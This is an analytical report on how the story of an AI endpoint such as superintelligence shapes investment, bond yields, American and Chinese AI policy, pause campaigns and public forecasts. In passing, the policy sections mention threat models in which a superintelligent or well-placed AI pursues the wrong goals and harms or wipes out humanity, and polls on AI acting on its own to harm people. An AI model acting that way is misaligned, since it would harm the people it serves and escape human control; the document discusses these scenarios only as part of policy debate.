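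| Chance of explosive growth | 30-year real interest rate | Average value of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 0 |
| 1% | 3.03% | $200 billion |
| 10% | 3.35% | $2 trillion |
| 50% | 5.3% | $10 trillion |
| 100% | 21.7% | $20 trillion |

A 1 percent chance of reaching the predicted endpoint would hardly affect the bond market, but it could be enough for a venture fund to invest billions. Low interest rates are therefore compatible with heavy investment based on the endpoint story.

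Other economists doubt that the formula works for AI. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not a single thing. For example, someone who expects AI to invent expensive treatments for ageing might save more to afford them. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, in which people differ in what they own. In the model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year while the interest rate on safe debt falls to nearly zero. If he is right, we can infer little from low rates about what investors expect from AI.

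### Bond markets when new models come out

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied changes in interest rates rather than their level. They chose 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model, and measured US government bond yields (the return an investor gets by buying at the current price) around each date. To test whether chance could explain the results, they repeated the analysis on 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real releases.

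Long-term yields fell around the releases, on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases by how forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting website, changed around them. The typical forecast date for general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. The fall in yields was significant only for the 17 releases that looked like good news about progress.

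The strength of the evidence depends on the period and the test. With 15 trading days on each side of a release, random dates matched the overall result about 4 percent of the time, after adjusting for testing many bonds at once. With 30 days on each side, they matched it 13 percent of the time, too often to rule out luck. For the 17 good-news releases, the figures were under 1 percent for the shorter period and 4 percent for the longer one. A stricter test, which shifted the bond data in time, gave weaker results. Neither the main American share index nor shares of the chipmaker Nvidia showed a clear pattern around the releases.

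The fall in yields is surprising because Chow and colleagues' theory says that good news about AI should raise them. Taken literally, the simplest model implies that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Thirty such revisions would total about 1.5 points, which is most of the normal growth in rich countries. It is hard to believe that better chatbots made bond traders that pessimistic. The model could also explain the fall if each release lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points, but that is no easier to believe.

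Caballero's model offers another explanation. If AI profits go to wealthy people who save most of their income, those people will buy more bonds and push yields down. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found a pattern that fits this fairly well, with yields falling around the release of closed models, which only their owners control, and rising around the release of open-weight models. Open models probably spread the gains more widely, although the two groups of releases also differ in other ways.

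The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* proposes that faster growth would make American government debt safer, because tax revenue would rise while much of the government's spending would not. It estimates that an extra tenth of a percentage point of productivity growth each year would raise the value of the debt by $1.3 trillion. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of insurance against an American default around AI model releases, which gives this explanation little support. Bondholders could also benefit from lower inflation, however.

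Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Their results suggest that AI news affects the bond market, one of the world's largest. But changes in ordinary growth, inequality or public finances could move yields by a tenth of a percentage point even if no investor expected AI to reach an endpoint.

### Spending and revenue

Investment is easier to measure than the beliefs behind it. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which build most of the data centres that AI runs on.

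| Year | Capital spending | Compared with US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

The 2026 figure comes mostly from the companies' own forecasts, while the 2027 figure is Wachter and Wachter's estimate. Both include spending outside the United States and on some warehouses and offices. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) reports a similar Goldman Sachs estimate of $765 billion for AI spending in 2026, rising to $1.6 trillion by 2031. At the height of the telecommunications boom in the late 1990s, the comparable share of GDP was about 1.5 percent.

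Revenue has also grown fast. AlgeriaTech reports that Anthropic's annual run-rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026. A business that grows fivefold in under six months would attract investors even without the singularity narrative. Companies that cannot meet demand also have an ordinary reason to build data centres.

Even Anthropic's valuation does not require a belief in superintelligence. Investors valued the company at $965 billion, about 20 times its annualized revenue in May. For them to earn 10 percent a year for five years, its annual revenue would have to reach about $310 billion, assuming the company was then worth five times its revenue, as a mature, profitable software firm might be. If it went public at $2 trillion, which was more likely than not according to prediction markets in September, the same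 return for investors at that price would require about $640 billion. That would be remarkable for such a young company, but it is still less than Walmart's annual sales.

The data centres need a lot of revenue too. About $600 billion of the 2026 spending is above the 2022 level. If the new equipment lasts six years and its owners want a return of 10 percent a year, it has to earn them about $138 billion a year after running costs. The estimated spending for 2027 would add another $215 billion a year. Current revenue does not cover these sums, so companies are betting on several more years of rapid growth, but the bet does not depend on a singularity.

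Wachter and Wachter reach a similar conclusion by working backwards from investment. They assume that the companies expect at least to break even on their last dollar of investment, and calculate that AI would have to become about 2.7 times as productive as before. That would add about 5 percentage points to American GDP by 2030. Their most extreme scenario adds 58 points, but it also assumes further jumps in productivity, chosen to match the range of the industry's own forecasts. The investment figures therefore support the 5-point estimate but not the 58-point one, which comes from the story. Their method also assumes that the companies are investing sensibly, so it cannot test whether they are.

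Some of the revenue also depends on AI investment. Microsoft received $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and OpenAI owed it another $6 billion at the end of that year, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). OpenAI accounts for about 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue, according to *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026). OpenAI raised $122 billion in one funding round, so investors' money can pass through OpenAI and appear in Microsoft's accounts as demand for AI. But much of what OpenAI pays comes from real demand by people who use ChatGPT. Microsoft does not publish its profit margin on these sales, which makes it harder to judge how healthy the business is.

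### Telling the explanations apart

Investors can believe both that AI will bring in revenue and that it will lead to superintelligence. While models and sales improve together, the two beliefs lead to the same decisions, and nobody has yet had to choose between them on a large scale. If revenue stalled while models kept improving, a company that builds for its customers would cut spending, but a company racing for superintelligence would try to borrow more. If models stopped improving while sales stayed strong, the first company would keep building and the second would lose its main reason to build.

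Spending also indicates how much investors are relying on future advances. Computers that answer customers' questions can pay for themselves at AI's current level of ability. A training run that costs more than the model could earn before being replaced makes sense mainly as a step towards more powerful AI. Loan terms can indicate this too. A lender who demands signed contracts from customers is relying on revenue, while one who accepts a repayment period longer than the life of the chips is relying on a much better future.

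The most useful figure would be the share of AI revenue that comes from customers who do not depend on AI investors. A hospital or bank that renews its subscription after a year has probably found the product useful, whereas a start-up paying for AI services with venture capital may disappear when its funding ends. Anthropic's prospectus will have to include audited accounts when it becomes public, and these should show how fast revenue is growing and how much remains after computing costs.

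## How does the story shape government policy?

Governments can fund AI, as investors do, but they can also forbid it or stop other authorities from regulating it. People have used the story of a decisive endpoint to argue for conflicting policies. Some want to build AI faster because they think a rival will otherwise reach the endpoint first. Others want to regulate AI or prohibit superintelligence because they think the endpoint is dangerous. A few conclude that governments should leave AI alone because they think nothing can stop it.

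An official who believes the story and expects superintelligence within ten years has a reason to act quickly, but which policy is right depends on other beliefs. Racing to build it makes sense if the winner will control what it builds and rivals will never agree to stop. A ban makes more sense if nobody could control superintelligence and rivals might agree to hold back.

Leaving AI alone is the hardest policy to justify by claiming that superintelligence is inevitable. Governments can't stop hurricanes, but they still set building standards and evacuate towns. They could also prepare for superintelligence, even if its arrival were certain. The argument for leaving AI alone also conflicts with the case for racing, because cutting regulations to speed up superintelligence would be pointless if it would arrive on the same date whatever governments did.

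### National AI strategies

Many governments set out their view of AI in a national strategy. *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) compares 14 documents that China, the United States, France and Germany published between 2017 and 2021, and finds that all four governments argued in much the same way.

Government AI strategies present AI as a historic force, either a complete break with the past or the next in a line of industrial revolutions. China's 2017 plan, for example, predicts that AI "will profoundly change human society and life and change the world". The strategies add that foreign competition makes AI a necessity, and a German strategy paper warns that in this phase of digitalisation "the fast beat the slow". They also describe the outcome as uncertain, which gives national leaders a role in shaping it. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this conflicts with the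 first claim, because a government cannot steer a force that nobody can influence.

The four governments wanted very different things from AI. Germany focused on manufacturing and on citizens' self-determination, while France hoped for better medicine and cleaner transport. The first Trump administration promised to remove barriers for American industry. China's plan included systems that would "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" to keep society stable. The governments' shared belief that AI was coming therefore did little to determine what they planned to do with it.

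"Inevitable" is often Bareis and Katzenbach's word rather than the governments' own. They cite a 2018 speech in which France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said the AI revolution was already happening, but in the same passage he said, "we have to choose, we have to make certain decisions". The strategies were also mostly about AI in general, and governments did not need to believe in a singularity to predict, correctly, that it would spread quickly. Bareis and Katzenbach did not compare these documents with strategies for other technologies, so they cannot show that governments write about AI any differently from hydrogen or 5G.

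For *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (2026), Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler analysed 22 European AI strategies, observed three drafting committees over six months and interviewed three people. They found that drafters deliberately used emotional language, combining fear of falling behind with hope and national pride. They argue that warnings about falling behind persuade readers only once AI's momentum seems hard to resist.

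Bucher and colleagues did not measure how readers felt or what they did afterwards, and many of the strategies predate the European Union's AI Act. The similarities also have a bureaucratic explanation, since the European Commission called on every member state in December 2018 to have an AI strategy by mid-2019. The governments were responding to the same request, so the 22 strategies are not independent evidence of what they believed.

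### Three imaginaries of AI risk

The arguments that reach governments come from groups with very different hopes. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three sociotechnical imaginaries, using one text for each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence, represents people worried about extinction. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen represents accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critical scholars, who focus on harms that AI already causes. The table compares the three imaginaries on four dimensions.

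| | MIRI, *The Problem* (2025) | Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) | DAIR, *Research Philosophy* (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future | Superintelligence with the wrong goals wipes out humanity. | Technology brings growth and abundance. | Communities help design technology and can refuse it. |
| Social order | AI laboratories are not taking the danger seriously. | Markets and entrepreneurs benefit everyone, and regulators get in the way. | Research should share power and money with marginalised people. |
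| Science and technology | AI could take over science and leave people behind. | More technology can solve any material problem. | Technology is political and is not always the answer. |
| Human agency | Governments can still agree to build an "off switch". | Entrepreneurs create progress if others let them. | Organised communities can change or reject AI. |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic, because each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. This use of the word is too broad. MIRI's warning is conditional, and the institute campaigns for an international halt because it thinks one is possible. DAIR defends the right not to build a technology at all, which is even further from a claim of inevitability. Andreessen comes closest to such a claim, but even he worries that regulation could prevent the future he wants.

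Oldenburg and Papyshev are more convincing when they argue that each text narrows the choices. A reader of MIRI's text might think the only options are a global halt or extinction, and a reader of Andreessen's might think every rule is an attack on progress. Oldenburg and Papyshev prefer regulators to watch how AI performs in use and adjust the rules as they learn. That approach suits harms that people can notice and correct, such as a biased hiring system. It gives less protection against an irreversible disaster, which is what worries MIRI.

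They also find determinism in almost every government policy they examine. They classify the EU's AI Act as deterministic because it sorts uses of AI into risk categories in advance, and Brazil's strategy because it treats AI as necessary for economic progress. By that standard, nearly any law written in anticipation of a problem is deterministic, so the label cannot distinguish governments that believe in an AI endpoint from those that don't.

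### The race in American documents

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made the most explicit official call to race towards an endpoint. The first recommendation in its annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which most writers would call superintelligence.

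A government can start a race because of a mistake about its rival and then find other reasons to finish it, as happened with the Manhattan Project. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because scientists feared that Germany would get one first. By late 1944 American intelligence had learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the project continued.

Later documents still describe a race, but with a different goal. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the government's web page for its July 2025 plan, describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. A race for dominance has no endpoint, because a country could lead in 2027 and fall behind in 2030.

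In December 2025 President Trump also used the supposed race with China as a reason to stop states such as California from making their own AI rules. His executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens with the claim that leadership in AI will promote American "dominance across many domains". It set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

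The next order dealt with a specific danger, but Trump nearly abandoned it. He called off the signing at short notice on 21 May 2026. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes him saying that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". He signed a revised order less than two weeks later (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). Earlier drafts had asked companies to give the government access to advanced models 90 days before release. The final version cut this to 30 days (Washington Technology, 2026, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*).

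*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, uses the phrase "global AI dominance" but does not mention AGI, superintelligence or any other endpoint. It requires officials to design classified tests of how well AI models can hack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose whether to take part, and the order expressly rules out its use to create a mandatory licence.

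In September, the government adopted "Super Intelligence," a name for AI's endpoint, as its word for AI in general. Trump signed an order titled *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which presents the era as already begun. Agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). The order followed a White House summit with technology executives, who signed a separate accord. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them on the same day.

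Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that Trump's order does not change existing laws. The order may therefore affect little beyond letterheads and websites. But it also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). Fletcher and Khan argue that companies' definitions of AGI are political instruments, because they influence what outsiders measure and which problems a company can put off. A government's definition could have the same effect. For example, if "super intelligence" covers ordinary spam filters, people who want to prohibit superintelligence will first have to explain that they mean something else.

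| Date | Document | Stated aim | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Commission's report to Congress | "racing to and acquiring" AGI | AGI, which the country should reach first |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | "global dominance" | None in the stated prize, which is standards, wealth and security |
| December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | "dominance across many domains" | None in the opening statement of purpose |
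| June 2026 | Order on advanced AI and security | "global AI dominance" and better cyber defence | None; the threshold depends on hacking ability |
| September 2026 | Order on terminology | Replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" | The name now refers to AI that already exists |

### Is China racing to AGI?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, argues that there is little evidence that the Chinese government is racing to build AGI, and that Americans who insist it is could provoke it to start. As in the race game described earlier, both sides can end up racing just because each believes the other will. The race story also makes any safety rule look as if it would help China.

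China's official plans mostly support him. Its 2017 strategy called AI "a new focus of international competition", but that describes rivalry over a whole industry. In August 2025 the government published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A government that expected one machine to decide the competition would probably care less about how many factories and clinics used today's AI.

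The best reply is that government plans are a poor guide to what Chinese companies will build. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said his goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence. The Chinese government could back such a company quickly if it seemed close to succeeding, and other countries might have little warning. American officials can therefore have good reason to want a lead even if they accept that China is not racing today.

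But a government can take some precautions without giving up its country's lead. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and the government examines each new model for 30 days before release. The lead in released models falls to five months and stays there, because companies can train the next model during the examination. The original 90 days would have cut the lead to three months, which would still leave American companies ahead.

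The calculation changes if superintelligence gives the first country to build it a permanent advantage, because a one-month lead could then decide the outcome. Endpoint framing strengthens the case for racing most through this claim. The argument holds only if the advantage appears before a rival a few months behind can catch up, and if it belongs to the government rather than to the machine or the company that owns the machine. None of the American documents in the table establishes either condition.

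### Calls to pause or prohibit

Campaigners for restraint have also invoked the endpoint that the singularity story predicts. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter that more than 30,000 people eventually signed. It asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter warned of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It also raised more immediate problems, including propaganda and job losses. No leading laboratory announced a pause. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in the month it was published.

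In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that people could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. Supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The statement treats superintelligence as AI's endpoint but rejects the claim that reaching it is inevitable.

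The pause letter based its limit on an existing model, but the prohibition covers a machine that nobody has built. The 2025 statement describes superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Regulators can't test for that before training starts, and testing afterwards might be too late. A workable law would have to stop companies earlier, at a point officials can measure.

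President Biden's 2023 executive order used computing power for this purpose. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations but did not forbid them. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Oldenburg and Papyshev object that such a threshold treats the amount of computing as a measure of danger. The threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then after three years a developer could match a model at the threshold with a twenty-seventh of the compute. The June 2026 order avoids this problem by testing what models can do, but a model must exist before it can be tested. A ban on building superintelligence would probably need both methods, with a compute limit that falls over time.

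Critics also doubt the research behind warnings of extinction. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. It found that AGI was usually ill defined and that many papers gave probabilities that nobody knows how to calculate. Some assumed, without explaining how, that AI would become conscious. Almost none discussed the chips, money, institutions and politics on which AI depends, so AI seemed to develop by itself.

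This is a serious criticism of the academic papers, but it applies to only part of the debate. The search took place in September 2024 and excluded blogs, books and reports by research groups, which Bareis and colleagues acknowledge dominate the discussion. Much of the detailed work on chips, electricity and spending appears there. The argument for existential risk also does not require conscious machines, because a system could do great harm if it planned well, had access to important computers and pursued the wrong goal.

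### When AGI outweighs everything else

The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies AI's effects on society, argued in 2025 that AGI had become "the argument to end all other arguments". If AGI might solve climate change, a data centre's pollution seems minor by comparison. The institute cited Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who said that people were not organised to solve climate change and that more computing power offered a better chance. It also argued that governments could use the race to AGI as an excuse for ignoring the harm that existing AI does to workers and patients.

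Some arithmetic shows why the argument is so powerful. Suppose AGI would add $20 trillion a year to the world's income. A rule that delayed it by one day would cost about $55 billion, far more than clean air around one data centre is likely to be worth. But suppose the delay also lowered the chance of human extinction by one in 100,000. If each of the world's eight billion lives is worth $1 million, the delay would save $80 billion on average, which would justify the rule. Nobody can measure a change in risk that small, or show that a pollution rule would delay AGI by a day. Once officials accept stakes of this size, the effects they can measure seem trivial, and their decision depends almost entirely on guesses.

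The AI Now Institute is less convincing when it treats the danger as mostly a myth that makes flawed products look powerful. It cited a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76 percent thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The researchers may be right, but governments now have urgent reasons to act that do not depend on AGI. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. In July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

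One way to tell whether a policy depends on the endpoint is to ask whether it would still make sense if AI stopped improving tomorrow. The June order passes this test. Its measures include helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities defend their computers, and they would need that help even against existing models. A Manhattan Project for AGI and a prohibition on superintelligence both fail the test. Such policies may still be wise, but their supporters have to defend a forecast as well as the policy.

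The AI Now Institute could fairly answer that urgency about hacking has not led to much regulation either, since the June order is voluntary. A government that responds quickly to the most dramatic danger can still neglect ordinary ones, and the order does nothing about AI in hiring, policing or medicine.

### Influence or shared wording?

Officials often use the same phrases as AI companies and campaigners, but that alone does not show who influenced whom. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they do not know how these ideas reach policymakers. Governments also had older reasons to compete in technology. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and gave Chinese military modernisation as a main reason.

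The Manhattan Project comparison can also support different projects. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which his order compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Its purpose is to use AI for scientific discovery, with the government's laboratories and data. Unlike the programme that the congressional commission had wanted a year earlier, it does not depend on reaching AGI first.

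There is better evidence of influence on the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. In September 2023 she repeated to the European Parliament a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, had published that May. In 2025 she told a conference on the EU's budget that AI was expected to approach human reasoning the following year, rather than around 2050. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission for the basis of that claim and received material that included public statements by Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. This links her forecast to company leaders but does not show that it changed the budget. The Commission had also proposed the AI Act in 2021, before either speech.

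Campaigners influenced AI legislation in California, although companies avoided their strictest demands. Bareis and colleagues report that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft SB 1047, which would have required safety tests for the most advanced models and made companies liable for some catastrophes. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a weaker law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

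Bareis and colleagues go too far when they cite Musk's alliance with Trump, and Peter Thiel's and Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance, as signs that existential-risk thinking has reached the centre of American policy. Andreessen's manifesto attacks such thinking, which is why Oldenburg and Papyshev use it to represent the opposite side. Musk did sign the pause letter, but his alliance with Trump is weak evidence of influence, because the administration did the reverse of what he had asked for when it revoked Biden's reporting rule and ruled out compulsory licensing.

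The June 2026 order is the best evidence that the race argument changed a particular American policy. Trump publicly said he called off the signing because of the country's lead, and the version he later signed asked for a third as much access time as earlier drafts. But either concern about China or companies' complaints would have led him to weaken the order, and the complaints may have mattered more to him. The drafts and the advice he received in those two weeks could show which did.

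## What does the story do to public expectations?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, although their government describes it as a race. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, in which 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent said too slowly (margin of error 2.9 percentage points). Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought the pace was too fast. An Associated Press story on the poll, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), adds that about eight in ten people considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

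The poll followed several weeks of alarming news. Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, had resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and company leaders had called for slower development. A single poll cannot show whether people's opinions are lasting or a reaction to news like this.

Another September poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that Americans wanted AI development slowed but not ended, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. People can also want a slowdown without believing that one is possible. Someone who thinks superintelligence is inevitable can say "too fast" as sincerely as someone campaigning for a pause. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, but they may have been judging politicians rather than whether anyone could control the technology.

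Regulation is popular in other countries too. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7. Even the least popular designs for regulation scored above the midpoint, and political ideology made no clear difference. The statement was easy to agree with, because regulation can mean anything from a warning label to a ban. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on surveys in more than 30 countries, reports that majorities in most of them think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, but that nervousness is growing. People who think well of current AI can still want slower development.

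The same question can also get very different answers from different groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two surveys on whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In July 2023, 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed that it should. The following year, about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did.

### When do people expect AGI?

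Americans seem to expect very advanced AI soon when pollsters ask about it in general terms. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed about 2,000 American adults. Its *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 49 percent expected "expert-level" AI within two years and 49 percent expected "superhuman" AI within five.

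Answers to more specific questions suggest that the public expects slower progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly runs a survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its eighth round, in April and May 2026, covered 205 experts, 52 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) and 601 members of the public, according to AIMultiple, a technology research firm. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when each group expected AI to succeed at 80 percent of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The typical superforecaster said 2028, the typical expert 2030 and the typical member of the public 2037.

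The prediction that superhuman AI will arrive by 2030 is hard to reconcile with the prediction that AI will struggle with a day's programming until 2037. The two surveys reached different people, which may explain part of the conflict. But "superhuman AI" is familiar from films and news stories, and people can give a date for it without working out what it would involve. The singularity story may therefore influence answers to questions about superhuman AI more than answers to questions about programming, although neither survey tested this.

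LEAP also asked the experts when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The typical expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If that happened, they expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039.

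News reports often give dates for AGI without saying that the forecasts assume it will arrive. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* called AGI "a matter of when, not if", based on AIMultiple's collection of about 8,600 predictions. LEAP's experts, however, left a 20 percent chance that it would not arrive this century. If the other 80 percent is split evenly before and after 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only 40 percent. For one person who held all these typical views, the chance would not reach 50 percent until about 2057.

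Small changes in wording can move expert forecasts by decades. In October 2023 a survey asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047, the date in the headline of PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. The survey asked other researchers the same question about occupations instead of tasks, and their date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should have been close together.

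| Who answered | What they had to date | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2025 | "Expert-level" AI | 49% said within two years |
| American adults, 2025 | "Superhuman" AI | 49% said within five years |
| Experts, spring 2026 | AGI, as agreed by most of the panel | 2050, if it comes by 2100 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, as agreed by most of the panel | 2047, if it comes by 2100 |
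| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better at every occupation | 2116 |

Reporting can introduce errors. The technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated a LEAP finding that experts saw only a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The panel had instead predicted what share of its members would later describe progress as rapid. A panellist who was certain progress would be moderate could still expect 23 percent of colleagues to call it rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers pointed this out.

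### How good are the experts' forecasts?

Experts may be underestimating how fast AI will improve. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts predicted that the best model would have a time horizon of 3.4 hours at an 80 percent success rate by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. METR's latest estimate is that its main measure of time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If the 80 percent horizon grew at that rate, it would pass eight hours in about five months. The typical expert had expected this to take until 2030. The experts' AGI dates could still be reasonable, because the definition of AGI covers many occupations besides software.

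The same experts expected AI to matter more in spring 2026 than they had in summer 2025. LEAP asked them to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. In spring, experts gave AI an 11 percent chance of reaching level 10, the level closest to a singularity. They thought an impact like electricity's was about three times as likely.

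People who answer expert surveys may also differ from those who ignore them. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom warned in the invitation to their 2012 and 2013 survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, that the results would reflect researchers' real views only if nearly everybody replied. They urged people to answer even if they thought the exercise was "futile or misguided", but most of those invited did not. About 15 percent replied to the large 2023 survey. LEAP chooses its own experts, and most of its public sample consists of unusually keen participants from earlier research. Weighting can match the sample's ages and incomes to those of the population, but it cannot correct for these participants' greater interest in forecasting.

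Experts can expect AGI to be decades away and still worry about AI, because AI could cause a catastrophe without being AGI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 78 percent of AI experts thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That figure does not measure when they expect AGI.

### Learning to like what seems likely

People who think something is going to happen anyway may start to like it more. In the week before the November 2000 US presidential election, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, gave each of 288 people one of five invented expert forecasts, ranging from a clear win for Al Gore to one for George W. Bush. Everyone then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be.

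Republicans liked Gore more when they thought he would win, and liked Bush less when they thought he would lose. Democrats' opinion of Gore also rose and fell with his chances, and they liked Bush slightly more when he seemed likely to win, though not to a statistically significant degree. People without a party showed no clear effect. Each person was randomly assigned a forecast, so people predicting whatever they already wanted cannot explain the pattern.

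In a second experiment, Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students there was a 20, 50 or 80 percent chance of a change in tuition fees. Students disliked a very large increase less when it seemed more likely. The likelihood of a small increase made no difference, presumably because they did not care enough about it to rationalize it. The students still preferred lower fees, so the effect reduced their opposition but did not make them support an increase.

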